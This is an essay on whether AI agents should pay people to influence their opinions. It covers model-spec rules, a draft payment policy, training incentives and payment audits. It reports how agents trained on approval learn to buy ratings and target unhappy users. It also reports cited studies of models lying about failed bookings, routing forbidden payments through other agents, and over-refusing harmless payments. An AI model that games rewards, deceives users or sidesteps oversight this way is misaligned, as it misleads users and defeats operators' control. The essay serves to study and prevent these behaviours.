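OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions, so they need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions. The new version is built around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most rules remain defaults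 that users and developers can change.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A model could reasonably infer from this that it shouldn't pay users to agree with it. But it could also infer from faithfulness to human intent that an operator who asked for higher turnout would be pleased if it offered people $5 to vote. Operators should therefore be more explicit about money when they give a model more freedom to work out what they want.

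One change to OpenAI's Model Spec weakens a rule that protected payees. In the 2025 version, a root rule required the model to minimise the side effects of its actions. OpenAI listed spending money and sending emails among these, and told the model to prefer the methods least disruptive to users and non-users. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that this is now a user-level principle that users can explicitly override. According to an AI model Mowshowitz consulted, the change makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

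That seems right for spending, since a user could always authorise a bigger budget. It is less clearly right for payees who aren't users. Someone who has received ten messages about a flower delivery never agreed to anything, but under the new version the agent's user can apparently waive the agent's usual care not to bother them.

Mowshowitz notes a helpful addition, which is that the model should not get around a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly. An agent that may not buy praise therefore shouldn't hire another agent to buy it. The new version also keeps a 2025 rule that the model must treat side effects as real, even when it seems to be in a test, unless somebody has told it otherwise. So an agent can't excuse a bad payment by guessing that the money was fake.

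OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, and Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, says that only real use will show how closely they follow it. Other developers have their own rules, including Microsoft, which published a rulebook in September. An operator should check the rules for the model it uses, but will probably still need to write its own rule about payments.

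### Four possible rules

The simplest rule is that the agent never pays people to influence their opinions or engagement. An agent trying to raise sales will meet thousands of borderline cases, and it could misread any exception to the rule, or a persuasive customer could exploit one. With a complete ban, the agent doesn't have to judge whether a disclosure is clear enough or whether a reward serves the person being paid.

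An agent banned from paying for influence would have to refuse payments that do a lot of good. Suppose a health service wants its agent to repeat the Swedish vaccination offer, worth about $24, with 10,000 people. If the offer had the same effect as in Sweden, about 420 more people would get vaccinated. The service would also pay thousands who would have been vaccinated anyway, so the total would be around $180,000, or about $430 for each extra vaccination. The service might well think that worthwhile. The agent would still have to tell a payment for influence from a wage or a survey fee, so the ban is less simple than it looks.

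**A ban on paying for opinions.** The agent could instead refuse only payments that depend on what someone thinks or claims to think. Such payments replace reasons with money, and the agent can usually spot them by asking whether someone with the opposite opinion would be paid the same.

But a $5 reward for voting passes that test if the voter can choose any candidate, even though it can be a federal crime. A dollar for every tenth conversation with a companion chatbot also passes. The rule also blocks some harmless payments, such as a film star's fee for praising a snack in a television commercial.

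A rule of **permission with disclosure** lets the agent make any payment if everyone affected knows who is paying, for what and why. Adults can then decide whether to take the money, and readers can decide how much to trust a paid post. American law on endorsements mostly works this way. The rule also covers payments that its author never thought of.

Its weakness is that a payment can be completely open and still be wrong. "Northway Kettles will refund your $40 as soon as you delete your bad review" is a threat, even though it tells the customer who is paying, how much and why.

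**Permission for any lawful order.** Finally, the agent could make any legal payment its operator orders. OpenAI supports this with a general argument that if it trained its models to choose which instructions to obey according to the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Voters can replace legislators, and customers can sue an operator, but neither can do much about the moral opinions of a model. The rule would also stop agents from making payments that no operator had ordered.

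The law has gaps. The FTC's endorsement rules don't cover candidates or ballot measures, so in some places an operator could probably order its agent to pay 300 people to oppose a carbon tax without saying they were paid. The agent may also not know which country's law applies when it sends money to a stranger's crypto wallet.

The table shows what an agent would do under each rule. It should make only the vaccination payment.

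| Payment | Complete ban | No payment for opinions | Disclosure | Lawful orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $24 for getting vaccinated, offered openly | Refuse | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| $5 for voting in a US federal election, for any candidate, offered openly | Refuse | Pay | Pay | Refuse |
| $5 for a five-star review that mentions the payment | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| $10 for a political post that hides the payment, where this is legal | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

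A workable rule can list a few payments the agent always refuses and allow any other payment only if the agent's operator orders it and it is disclosed.

### Should agents face stricter rules than companies?

Companies lawfully pay for attention every day. A car dealer might offer a $50 gift card for a test drive, and a software company might buy lunch for anyone who sits through a presentation. If a marketing assistant can offer someone $20 to spend half an hour reading an article, it isn't obvious why an agent shouldn't make the same offer, since the exchange is the same for the reader.

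A stricter rule for agents could also be easy to avoid. An operator could have the agent draft the offers and an employee press "send", which would satisfy the rule without helping the people being paid. Large companies could afford that employee, but a charity with two staff might not, so the rule would burden small organisations most.

The usual reply is that agents work on a much larger scale. Suppose a human marketing assistant writes 40 offers a day and words one in 50 badly, for instance by hinting that only happy customers will get paid. That is about four bad offers in a working week. An agent with the same error rate that sends 50,000 offers in a morning sends 1,000 bad ones. Thousands of operators may also use the same model and repeat the same mistake.

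Companies have sent mass emails for decades, and few people think each one needs special rules. A person can read a mass email before it goes out because every recipient gets the same text, whereas an agent may write a new message for each person. The operator can remove most of this difference by approving one text for the agent to use, so the scale of an agent's messaging is a better argument for fixed wording than for a ban.

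Agents can also offer each person a different amount. Suppose a property developer's agent offers 1,000 residents $5 to watch a video about a new housing estate, and 600 accept. It offers $20 to the other 400, and half accept. It then offers $100 to the remaining 200, who have already refused twice. Some of them may object to the estate on principle, so the agent's largest offers go to the people who least want to take the money. With a fixed offer of $5, the agent would have stopped after their first refusal.

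The developer raises its offers until they overcome a resident's reluctance. This differs from the way shops tailor prices with coupons and student discounts, which make it cheaper for customers to get something they want. The residents who accepted $5 would also have reason to feel cheated when they heard about the $100. A fixed price solves both problems and costs an honest operator very little.

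The best argument for stricter rules concerns trust. A user who asks an assistant for help with a budget may reveal that they are behind on the rent, and the assistant could then offer them $10 on the day they need it most. A billboard can't target a driver this way. Users may also assume that their assistant's suggestions are meant to help them. People already expect more from a doctor or a financial adviser than from an advertiser, so a higher standard for assistants wouldn't be unique to machines. That standard applies to an agent that gives someone advice, and much less to one that posts a task for strangers.

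Refusing to make these payments has drawbacks too. If the agent turns down the health service, the 420 people who would have been vaccinated are worse off, and perhaps so are the people around them. If it refuses to pay people to listen to a podcast, the podcast's makers only have to find listeners some other way. Anyone who wants a stricter rule should say which of these payments it would stop.

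On balance, an agent should follow stricter rules than a company does about how it makes an offer, including using a fixed text and a single price. It needs few extra limits on paying strangers for their attention, but many more on paying people it advises. If the operator can't make the agent keep to the fixed text and price, the case for a complete ban is much stronger.

### A draft rule

OpenAI separates hard rules, which users and developers can't override, from defaults, which they can. It also argues for writing rules down even for a capable model, because a model rarely knows a user's full situation and people can't debate a rule that exists only as the model's judgment. The draft below is addressed to the agent and also separates hard rules from defaults.

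> A payment is anything of value, including credits, prize draws and gifts to others. It is for influence if its purpose is to change what someone thinks, says publicly, gives attention to or supports. Never offer or make a payment, directly or through others, that depends on voting, registering to vote, political support, or a particular opinion, rating or review. Never make anything you already owe someone depend on these. No instruction overrides these two prohibitions. Offer any other payment for influence only if the operator has approved its purpose, wording, price and budget. Offer everyone the same price, say who is paying and why, and require the people paid to tell their audience. Send at most one reminder. Offer payments to people you advise only towards goals they chose. The operator may tighten these conditions but not relax them. The conditions do not apply to pay for work,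 fees for answers of any kind, or refunds or apologies that ask for nothing in return, but the prohibitions still do. If you are unsure, ask the operator.

The operator approves a type of payment, not each transfer. OpenAI warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions may teach them to approve everything automatically. Someone asked to approve 300 separate $1 payments will soon stop reading the requests.

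Users and payees can't change the rule, but a user can tell the agent to stop making them offers or choose a goal for it to reward, such as running three times a week. A payee who writes "your boss said I could have double" doesn't raise the amount the agent may pay. A person who runs an agent with their own money is both its operator and its user, so the operator's limits apply to them.

The sentence "No instruction overrides this paragraph" is harder to make true. If the operator puts the rule in its own instructions to an OpenAI model, the rule has a developer's authority, so users can't override it, but the operator can still delete it if sales are poor. Only OpenAI could make it a root rule, which operators can't override either. Until the company that makes the model does something similar, the operator can at least require a second person, preferably one with no sales target, to approve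 any change to the paragraph.

The draft is stricter than American law in places. An agent that follows it can't hire an influencer to write a favourable post, even if the post discloses the payment. An operator who wants such a post can have an employee arrange it. The restriction adds little work for operators, because a person can easily handle a few such contracts, and it prevents an agent from ordering 300 of them.

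Examples would help the model apply the rule. OpenAI tries to choose examples near the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, though Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. "Should you bribe a voter?" would be too obvious to help here. The five examples below are more informative.

### Five tests

A bank wants its agent to offer customers a $25 referral bonus for each friend who opens an account. The customer can say anything to the friend, even "the app is terrible but the interest rate is good", so the payment doesn't depend on an opinion. But the customer earns nothing unless the friend joins, which gives the customer a reason to exaggerate, so the friend needs to know about the bonus. The bank could put "Sam gets $25 if you open an account" on the sign-up page, which is more reliable than trusting the customer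 to mention it. The agent can make the offer if the page carries that notice and the bank has approved the wording and the amount.

The answer changes if the agent also advises customers about their money. Someone who asks it how to pay off a credit card isn't trying to recruit friends for the bank, so the agent shouldn't bring up the bonus. The bank can advertise it elsewhere, such as on a public page about its accounts.

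Suppose an agent offers 1,000 customers $5 each to complete a ten-question survey, whatever their answers. The payment is exempt, so the agent needs only a budget. But if most of the questions are like "Did you know that our new kettle uses 20% less electricity?", the agent should treat the fee as a payment for influence, even if the operator calls it a survey.

The draft also doesn't prevent misleading uses of an honest survey. Even if the agent follows the payment rule, the operator could publish only the flattering answers. The operator needs a separate rule about reporting results.

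Suppose a company offers to match customers' donations to a food bank dollar for dollar, up to $10,000. The definition includes gifts to others because the company is offering something of value to change what customers support, even though they receive nothing themselves. The agent can make the offer if the company has approved it and the agent says the money comes from the company.

The agent should also find out what happens if customers give only $6,000. If the company will then donate $6,000, the offer is true. If the company plans to give the food bank $10,000 regardless, customers' donations don't add to its gift, and the agent would be deceiving customers by calling it a match. If the company offers to give the food bank $5 for every five-star rating, the agent must refuse, because the rating would mislead buyers just as much as if the customer had kept the $5.

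**A goodwill credit.** A customer complains that a parcel arrived a week late, and the agent gives them a $15 credit. This is exempt, although it is loosely a payment for influence, since the company presumably hopes the customer will think better of it. The agent is apologizing and asks for nothing in return, and the customer keeps the credit even if they are still angry.

The agent could easily spoil this by adding "We'd love it if you could leave us a review!" to the same message. The customer might reasonably think the company expects a kind review in return for the $15. The agent should leave the request out, and invite this customer to review the product only when it invites everyone else. It should also give the same credit to people who complain privately as to those who complain on social media. Otherwise it is paying for silence, and customers will learn to complain publicly.

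An operator might tell its agent to send a $5 credit to everyone who gives the operator's kettle five stars. The agent must refuse, even if the operator says that its lawyers have approved the plan or that every customer will disclose the credit. The agent can suggest paying $5 for any honest rating, with the payment disclosed, and offer to draft the invitation.

The operator might then try to get the same result in two steps. One agent lists the customers who gave five stars, and another sends each of them $5 as "customer appreciation". If the second agent knows how the first chose the names, it should refuse, because the payment still depends on the rating. If it sees only names and amounts, it can't tell, and the operator's other controls will have to catch the payment.

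The agent's duty ends with refusing and explaining why. The 2025 Model Spec bars a model from acting as an enforcer of the law, so the agent shouldn't report the operator to the FTC or warn the customers on its own initiative. This will sometimes leave a dishonest operator free to send the credits by hand. But an agent that reported every suspected crime would also report innocent people, based only on the parts of the business it happened to see.

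## Training a model to keep the rule

Training can give an agent habits that conflict with a clear rule about payments in its instructions. Developers usually finish training a language model with reinforcement learning. The model generates many responses, a scoring system rates them, and the software adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. If the score includes users' approval, such as a thumbs-up, and the agent can send money, it may learn to pay users for approval without anyone telling it to.

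An agent can learn to pay for good ratings without planning to. Suppose a shop's agent is allowed to give credits to customers whose parcels arrive late. In a few of its thousands of practice conversations, it happens to add that a good rating would be appreciated. Those conversations get more thumbs-ups, so training makes the sentence more common. Versions that tie the credit to the rating more bluntly get even more.

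### The price of an approval

Suppose 1,000 users rate an agent, and 60% approve. The agent then offers a $1 credit to anyone who approves, and approval rises to 75%. It pays all 750 people who approve, including the 600 who would have approved anyway, so it spends $750 to gain 150 approvals, or $5 each. If an approval is worth more than $5 in the training reward, training will favour the offer.

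Scores are normally in points, so the value of an approval in dollars depends on how many points the agent loses for each dollar it spends. If the agent earns one point per approval and loses c points per dollar, it scores 600 without the offer and 750 − 750c with it, so the offer raises its score whenever c is less than 0.2. If the developer didn't think to penalize spending, c is zero and the offer raises the score by 150 points.

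Raising the charge to 0.3 points per dollar means the original offer no longer improves the agent's score. But the agent can spend less by making the offer only to the 400 users who weren't going to approve. If the same 150 of them accept, the credits cost $150, or $1 for each extra approval, and the agent scores 750 − 150c, where c is the charge in points per dollar.

| Points lost per dollar | No offer | Offer to everyone | Offer only to unhappy users |
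|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 750 | 750 |
| 0.1 | 600 | 675 | 735 |
| 0.3 | 600 | 525 | 705 |
| 1.2 | 600 | −150 | 570 |

A penalty for spending therefore changes when paying for approval is worthwhile, but the agent still has a motive to do it. A moderate penalty also gives the agent a reason to work out who is unhappy. A penalty of 1.2 points per dollar stops both offers, at least until the agent finds people who will approve for 50 cents. It also takes away 48 points for a $40 refund, so the agent would learn to avoid refunds that customers are owed.

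An operator can create the same pressure without training a model. Suppose a shop tries ten sets of instructions for its agent and keeps the one with the best ratings. If one set happens to make the agent generous with credits, the shop may choose it without knowing why it did so well.

### What the evidence covers

No published study seems to have tested whether an agent with money to spend learns to buy people's approval, and the closest work is about other behaviour. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) gives agents a wallet for buying data, and reports that they paid again in 52 of 108 encounters where a seller asked for a second payment for data they already had. In *PoliticalSim* (2026), simulated interest groups can promise money to legislators' campaign funds in exchange for votes, but they didn't have to learn this because their instructions explicitly permit it. *Used Car Salesbots?*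 (2026) reports strategic deception by bargaining agents, and warns of the risk when developers train agents to maximise financial gain.

There is much better evidence that training on approval can teach a model to influence people in other ways. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the ticket-booking tool returned an error and users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In another, users talked about problems such as drug use, and only 2% of them would reward the model for encouraging a harmful habit. The model learned to recognise those users and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

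The second result matters most for payments, because offering credits only to unhappy users is the same strategy. However, the users in the experiment were language models, and the researchers chose situations where they expected trouble. The experiment shows that a few rounds of training can produce this behavior in a model that starts out well behaved, but it can't show how often this happens in real products.

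Meta has tried something similar with real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of its chatbot to earn more "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users can leave on a message. They weighted hearts at 0.1 in one version and 0.3 in the other, alongside fixed weights for helpfulness and safety.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
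|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so the model had learned to say goodbye, sometimes when the user wasn't leaving. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. This was fairly harmless, and hearts were still rare after a 28% increase, from about 10 in every 10,000 messages to 13. But nobody at Meta had asked for more goodbyes, and a chatbot that could spend money could have sought hearts more directly by paying users for them.

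OpenAI had a more serious failure in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, so OpenAI released it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release.

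That trial compared versions partly by how much users approved of them, so a model that paid users a dollar for each thumbs-up would also have passed.

Training models to compete for an audience can also make them less honest. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to win over simulated shoppers, voters and social media users. Harmful behaviour such as misrepresentation or disinformation increased in nine of ten combinations of model and behaviour, despite instructions to stay truthful. The most alarming figure is a 188.6% rise in one model's disinformation on social media, but the rise was from a low rate, 1.66% of posts, to 4.79%. The other model's disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

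Two papers from autumn 2026 question how much of a model's flattery comes from human approval. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of human choices between chatbot answers. In the collection with the largest gap, people preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time. In the collection with the smallest gap, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. Agreeing was also often correct, because the user was right.

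*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models for flattery after each stage of training. Most of the flattery was present before the models learned from preferences between answers, and that stage increased it in only four of nine comparisons.

These results don't contradict Meta's or OpenAI's experience, since neither paper studied a company training directly on its own users' reactions. But they suggest that an agent could pick up bad payment habits without being rewarded for approval. Models learn from text that presumably includes plenty of emails offering $5 off for a five-star review, and an agent that has learned to write like a marketer may write a similar email.

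### Removing approval from the score

The most direct remedy is to stop rewarding approval. The developer removes everything from the training score that depends on what users think or feel, such as ratings, hearts and compliments, and replaces it with facts about the work, such as whether a refund reached the customer's account. The agent then gains nothing in training from paying users for good ratings.

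Replacing ratings with another reward can bring back the agent's motive to pay people. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) uses customers' purchases as the reward. Purchases are a firmer measure than ratings, but an agent can use discounts to get customers to buy. It can also pay them to return. If the agent is rewarded when fewer customers reopen complaints, it could learn to send $10 to people who promise not to reopen theirs.

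Developers also often use another language model as a judge, and a judge can reward answers that win approval even without access to users' ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model against scoring instructions that stressed values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The model inappropriately agreed with users about three percentage points more often than when the instructions played those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen ones had effects in both directions. Still, a judge instructed to reward "customer care" might well give a high score to a warm message with a $15 credit attached, so its input needs to include what the agent paid and on what condition.

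Dropping ratings also throws away useful information because, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ignoring ratings only from users who received an offer would give the agent a reason to pay people. If a thumbs-down lowers its score and an ignored rating doesn't, the agent can protect its score by sending money to anyone who seems annoyed. It is safer to keep ratings out of the score and have people read them to find faults.

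### Giving no credit for a changed mind

Sometimes approval has to stay in the score, for example when the agent gives advice and only the people it advises can say whether it helped. The developer then needs to reward only approval that the agent earned without paying for it.

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) offer a way to train a model to keep the rule. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to harm by deliberate interference, and give a person's political beliefs as an example. The developer diagrams how the agent's actions lead to its reward and marks every route that passes through the delicate part. Training then gives credit only for effects that reach the reward by other routes.

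To calculate this, let a be the action the agent is considering, ā a harmless default action, and Z the delicate part of the world. The agent's score for a is

U(a, Z(ā))

which is the reward it would get from doing a if Z stayed as it would have been under ā. Changing Z earns the agent nothing because the calculation puts Z back.

In the paper's example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but somebody is standing on the path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and earns 10 points. If the person's position is treated as delicate, the agent scores its plan as though the person were still on the path. The short way then earns nothing, so the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way, because it ignores only the changes it causes.

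For the $1 credit, the action is making the offer and the default is giving the same help without it. Under that default, the 1,000 users would have given 600 approvals, so the agent scores 600 − 750c if it makes the offer and 600 if it doesn't. Any charge for spending therefore lowers the agent's score if it makes the offer. With no charge, the scores are equal, so the agent has no reason to make the offer or to avoid it. The method would suit an agent that pays people $20 to read an article, because the agent could be rewarded for getting the article read but not for changing the reader's mind.

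The developer can easily put the boundary in the wrong place. If the developer marks only people's opinions as delicate, the agent can still get credit from users who take the dollar and click "approve" without changing their minds. If the developer blocks every route through opinions, the agent gets no credit for good advice, which wins approval by making users think well of it. The calculation has to exclude the approval that the offer adds and count the approval that the help adds.

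The developer also has to find the figure without the offer, which is 600. For a single offer, it can withhold the offer from a random group and count how many approve. For a longer relationship, in which Monday's credit affects what a user asks on Thursday, Farquhar and colleagues show that experiments alone can't generally separate the routes. The developer then needs a simulation or further assumptions, and simulated customers may not respond to a dollar as real customers do.

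An agent with no motive to influence people can still influence them. In a simulated news recommender, Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate, and those preferences drifted more slowly with almost no loss of accuracy. They still drifted because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw, and even random recommendations changed their preferences somewhat. An agent that sends credits for an innocent reason could likewise sway ratings by accident. The paper tested this method only on the ice cream puzzle and this simulation, so the method still needs testing on a language model that can spend money.

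### Training on the rule and its reasons

A developer can also teach the model the payment rule. OpenAI uses a technique called deliberative alignment, in which a model learns the text of its rules and practises reasoning about them before it answers. For payments, the developer would first write varied requests. The model would answer each one with the rule included in the request, explaining which part applies and why. A judge that also has the rule would discard the bad answers. The developer would then train the model on the good ones with the rule removed from the request, so the model has to recall it.

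Teaching a model the reasons for the rule helps it handle cases that the rule's author didn't foresee. A model that has learned only "never pay for a rating" may still enter customers who leave five-star reviews in a prize draw. If it has also learned that a bought rating misleads later customers, it has a reason to refuse the draw.

OpenAI says that deliberative alignment is "not a complete solution", partly because a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then misbehave in new situations. Training can also distort a model's reasoning so that it justifies whatever is rewarded. When Williams and colleagues gave their models a private scratchpad, the models nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good. An agent that has learned to buy ratings might likewise sincerely describe its $5 payment as a goodwill gesture.

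Developers also can't rely on lessons about the rule to outweigh a score that favours breaking it. Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into their models' training, up to three quarters of the data in some runs, and the harmful behaviour hardly fell. The models did better on safety tests, which made them look safer than they were. Those examples weren't about the specific behaviour, so lessons on payments might work better, but a developer should still fix the score before teaching the rule.

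### Pairs that differ only in the condition

If every forbidden payment in the training data involves votes or star ratings, and every permitted one involves parcels or photographs, the model can classify every example correctly from its subject alone. It will then refuse to pay for an honest review and agree to pay for praise of a photograph. Paired examples prevent this by keeping the person, amount and wording the same and changing only the condition attached to the payment.

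| The agent should pay | The agent should refuse |
|---|---|
| $5 for a review, good or bad, that mentions the payment | $5 for a good review that mentions the payment |
| A $15 credit for a late parcel | A $15 credit for a late parcel once the customer deletes a complaint |
| $20 for reading an article | $20 for reading an article and agreeing with it |
| $5 for an interview with any adult in the town | $5 for an interview with any adult in the town who has voted |

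The operator has approved each payment in the left column that needs approval under the rule. Many examples in OpenAI's Model Spec also pair a good answer with a bad one. In one, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and in the bad answer the assistant insists on discussing the ethics first.

Payment training also needs bad answers of that kind, because a model can obey a prohibition by refusing everything. If 10 of 1,000 payment requests are forbidden, a model that refuses all 1,000 makes no forbidden payments, and would look perfect to a developer who counted only those. But it also denies 990 people money for their refunds, surveys and photographs. A model that wrongly refuses just 5% of the harmless requests still turns away about 50 people to stop 10 bad payments. No published study seems to have measured how often agents refuse harmless payments, so a developer would have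 to count refusals of both forbidden and harmless requests.

Short pairs also miss conditions that appear only over time, such as giving further work only to people whose reviews were positive. So some pairs need histories that span several weeks and differ only in who was invited back.

### When the agent finds a substitute

A model that has learned not to send money for approval may instead offer gifts, discounts, prize draws or faster service on the same condition. If the charge for spending covers only transfers from the wallet, a $1 discount on the next order adds nothing to it. The discount also costs the operator less than the credit, because some customers will never use it. If half of the 750 customers use the discount, and it persuades as many people as the credit did, each extra approval costs $2.50 instead of $5.

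Williams and colleagues saw a substitution of this kind, without money involved. They used a second model to remove bad conversations from the training data, which stopped the booking agent from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The agent instead began talking users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This also avoided the thumbs-down, and the second model was worse at detecting it.

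An agent can also have another agent pay people. If a marketing agent asks a customer service agent to "thank our happiest reviewers", the credits appear in the second agent's records, and the first agent gets the approvals at no charge. The developer can charge the first agent for everything spent at its request, and include paired training examples in which one agent asks another for help. The second agent's examples have to show it asking how the first agent chose the reviewers.

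It helps to write each forbidden example in several forms, with the same condition attached to a credit, a gift card, a discount and a donation to the customer's favourite charity. This list will never be complete. Payment rules also don't forbid flattery, which costs nothing, so an agent that is still rewarded for approval but can no longer pay for it will probably flatter people more.

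## Limiting and auditing the payments

However carefully a developer trains a model, it will sometimes try to make a payment it shouldn't. The ordinary software between the model and the wallet can block any payment that breaks a limit, even if a customer has persuaded the model to make it. The operator still has to check afterwards what the agent paid for, because a payment can stay within every limit and still buy somebody's opinion.

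### Limits outside the model

Suppose Northway Kettles wants its agent to offer customers $10 for an honest review. Northway could let the model write each offer and name the sum, but it is safer to store one approved offer in the payment software:

| Field | Stored value |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Collecting honest reviews of the kettle |
| Condition | A review, good or bad, that mentions the payment |
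| Price | $10, once per customer |
| Who can receive it | Anyone who bought the kettle in May |
| Limits | 200 offers and $2,000 in total |
| Approved by | A named employee, with the date |

The software blocks any payment that doesn't match a stored offer. It also draws the customers at random from the list of buyers, because a model that chose them could invite only the ones who seemed happy.

Northway can also withhold the star rating from the program that releases the $10, so that the program can't base the payment on it. The program only has to check that the review exists and mentions the payment, which a simple text search can do.

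A limit on what an agent can pay each person doesn't cap its total spending. Dakota, a payment provider, requires an overall ceiling whenever an operator adds an approved payee, because without one each payee has a separate budget. With a limit of $10 per person and 20 approved people, an agent can spend $200. If someone adds another 480 people, it can spend $5,000, even though nobody has raised a limit. The operator should also cap the number of offers. Otherwise, an agent with $500 could promise $5 to 50,000 people, and an offer to pay for a vote can be a crime even if nobody is paid.

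A list of approved payees works well for suppliers, but an agent that deals with the public can't know everyone's name in advance. Northway solves this by approving a group, the May buyers, and checking each person against an order number. A wallet address would be a poor substitute for the order number because one person can open 40 wallets.

A person should approve any sensitive payment offer before the agent can make it. Mehta and Deshkumar, who studied RentAHuman, suggest that marketplaces require this approval when a task's price, category or number of workers passes a set threshold. An operator could also require it for political surveys, health rewards, offers to more than 100 people, and any offer to somebody the agent advises.

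A delay gives people time to catch mistakes. This matters most for crypto payments because, as *Agent Money Benchmark* points out, a transfer that has settled on a blockchain stands even if the agent later revises its answer. But holding the $10 for a day doesn't retract the offer, and by then the customer has already written the review. It is better to delay most of the offers. The software can send the offer to 20 customers, wait a day while someone reads the replies, and then send the rest. Refunds and other money the operator already owes shouldn't have to wait.

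The same limits have to cover discount codes and anything else of value that the agent can give.

### What AP2 records

Payment standards for agents mostly provide proof that someone authorised a purchase. In AP2, which Google donated to the FIDO Alliance, each purchase has two signed records called mandates. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a Checkout Mandate covers what the agent is buying and a Payment Mandate covers the payment. Users who are present approve the final purchase directly. If they will be away, they sign a set of limits beforehand, and the agent later signs the final purchase.

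AP2's *Payment Mandate* includes the payee, the amount, the card or account, a code that ties the payment to one checkout, and optionally a payment date. The user can limit which payees the agent pays, the size of each payment, the total budget, how often the agent pays, and the earliest and latest dates. An operator could use the earliest date to enforce a delay. After the purchase, signed receipts confirm whether it went through. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts show what each party saw and agreed to, and nobody can plausibly deny their signature.

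Neither mandate has a field for why the agent paid somebody, or for what the payee had to think or say. AP2 also defines the payee as a merchant, which doesn't fit a customer who gets $10 for a review. The standard leaves the contents of the checkout open, so an operator could perhaps register the customer as a merchant and list the item for sale as "one five-star review". Every signature would be valid, and nothing in the standard would stop the payment, even though the record would include the forbidden condition.

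BIAN's *Agent Governance Protocol*, a rival to AP2 from a banking standards group, similarly criticizes AP2 for not recording the policy that permitted a payment, who approved the agent's instructions, or the reasoning that led to the purchase. It argues that this leaves no evidence for resolving disputes. Part of this criticism seems out of date, since BIAN uses AP2's older names for the mandates, and version 0.2 of AP2 has signed approvals and rules for disputes. However, AP2 still doesn't record the policy or the reasoning.

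An operator could fill the gap, because AP2 lets anyone define a new limit by giving it a unique name, a list of fields and a procedure for checking it. A "purpose" limit might allow only "survey fee" and "honest review". Ordinary software would check this limit, so it could confirm that the stated purpose was on the list but not that the payment was really for that purpose. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* also describes an error that a merchant or card provider can return to bring the user back to approve a purchase personally, which would suit the sensitive categories.

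Until a standard has such a field, the operator can keep the offer, the condition and the proof in its own records, filed under the payment's transaction number.

### Inspecting the ledger

An audit starts with the ledger, which lists everything of value that the agent, or another agent at its request, has given out. For each payment, the auditor compares the transfer, the message that made the offer, the proof of what the payee did, and the purpose the agent gave. *Agent Money Benchmark* grades agents' purchases in much the same way, by matching settled payments to sellers' quotes, deliveries and the agent's expense report.

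Mismatches in the records are the most useful thing to check. A transfer with no recorded offer may be payment for a bargain made elsewhere. If an offer has no matching transfer, someone may have followed an account and never received the promised dollar. If the agent labeled 60 credits "goodwill" and 55 of them went out within an hour of a customer deleting a complaint, the label is probably wrong.

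The auditor also has to search the right logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It had missed a set of transcripts in which models also had internet access, and these contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, scanning them for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by the scan, and the wider search found no other case as serious.

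An operator should likewise search every log that could show an agent giving someone something. Searching only the marketing agent's records would miss a customer service agent that has started rewarding positive reviews.

### Seven screening rules

The auditor has thousands of offers to check and needs a filter like Anthropic's first scan. Mehta and Deshkumar tried one on their 303 RentAHuman tasks, using seven rules that match particular words or numbers.

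| What the rule looks for | Tasks flagged | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Creating accounts | 8 | 0 |
| Shared passwords or logins | 4 | 0 |
| Payment or contact outside the site, such as on Telegram | 18 | 0 |
| Getting past passcodes or other login checks | 1 | 0 |
| Secrecy or impersonation | 2 | 0 |
| Many workers at a low price | 35 | 1 |
| Paying for social media follows | 5 | 0 |
| Any of the seven | 52 | 1 |

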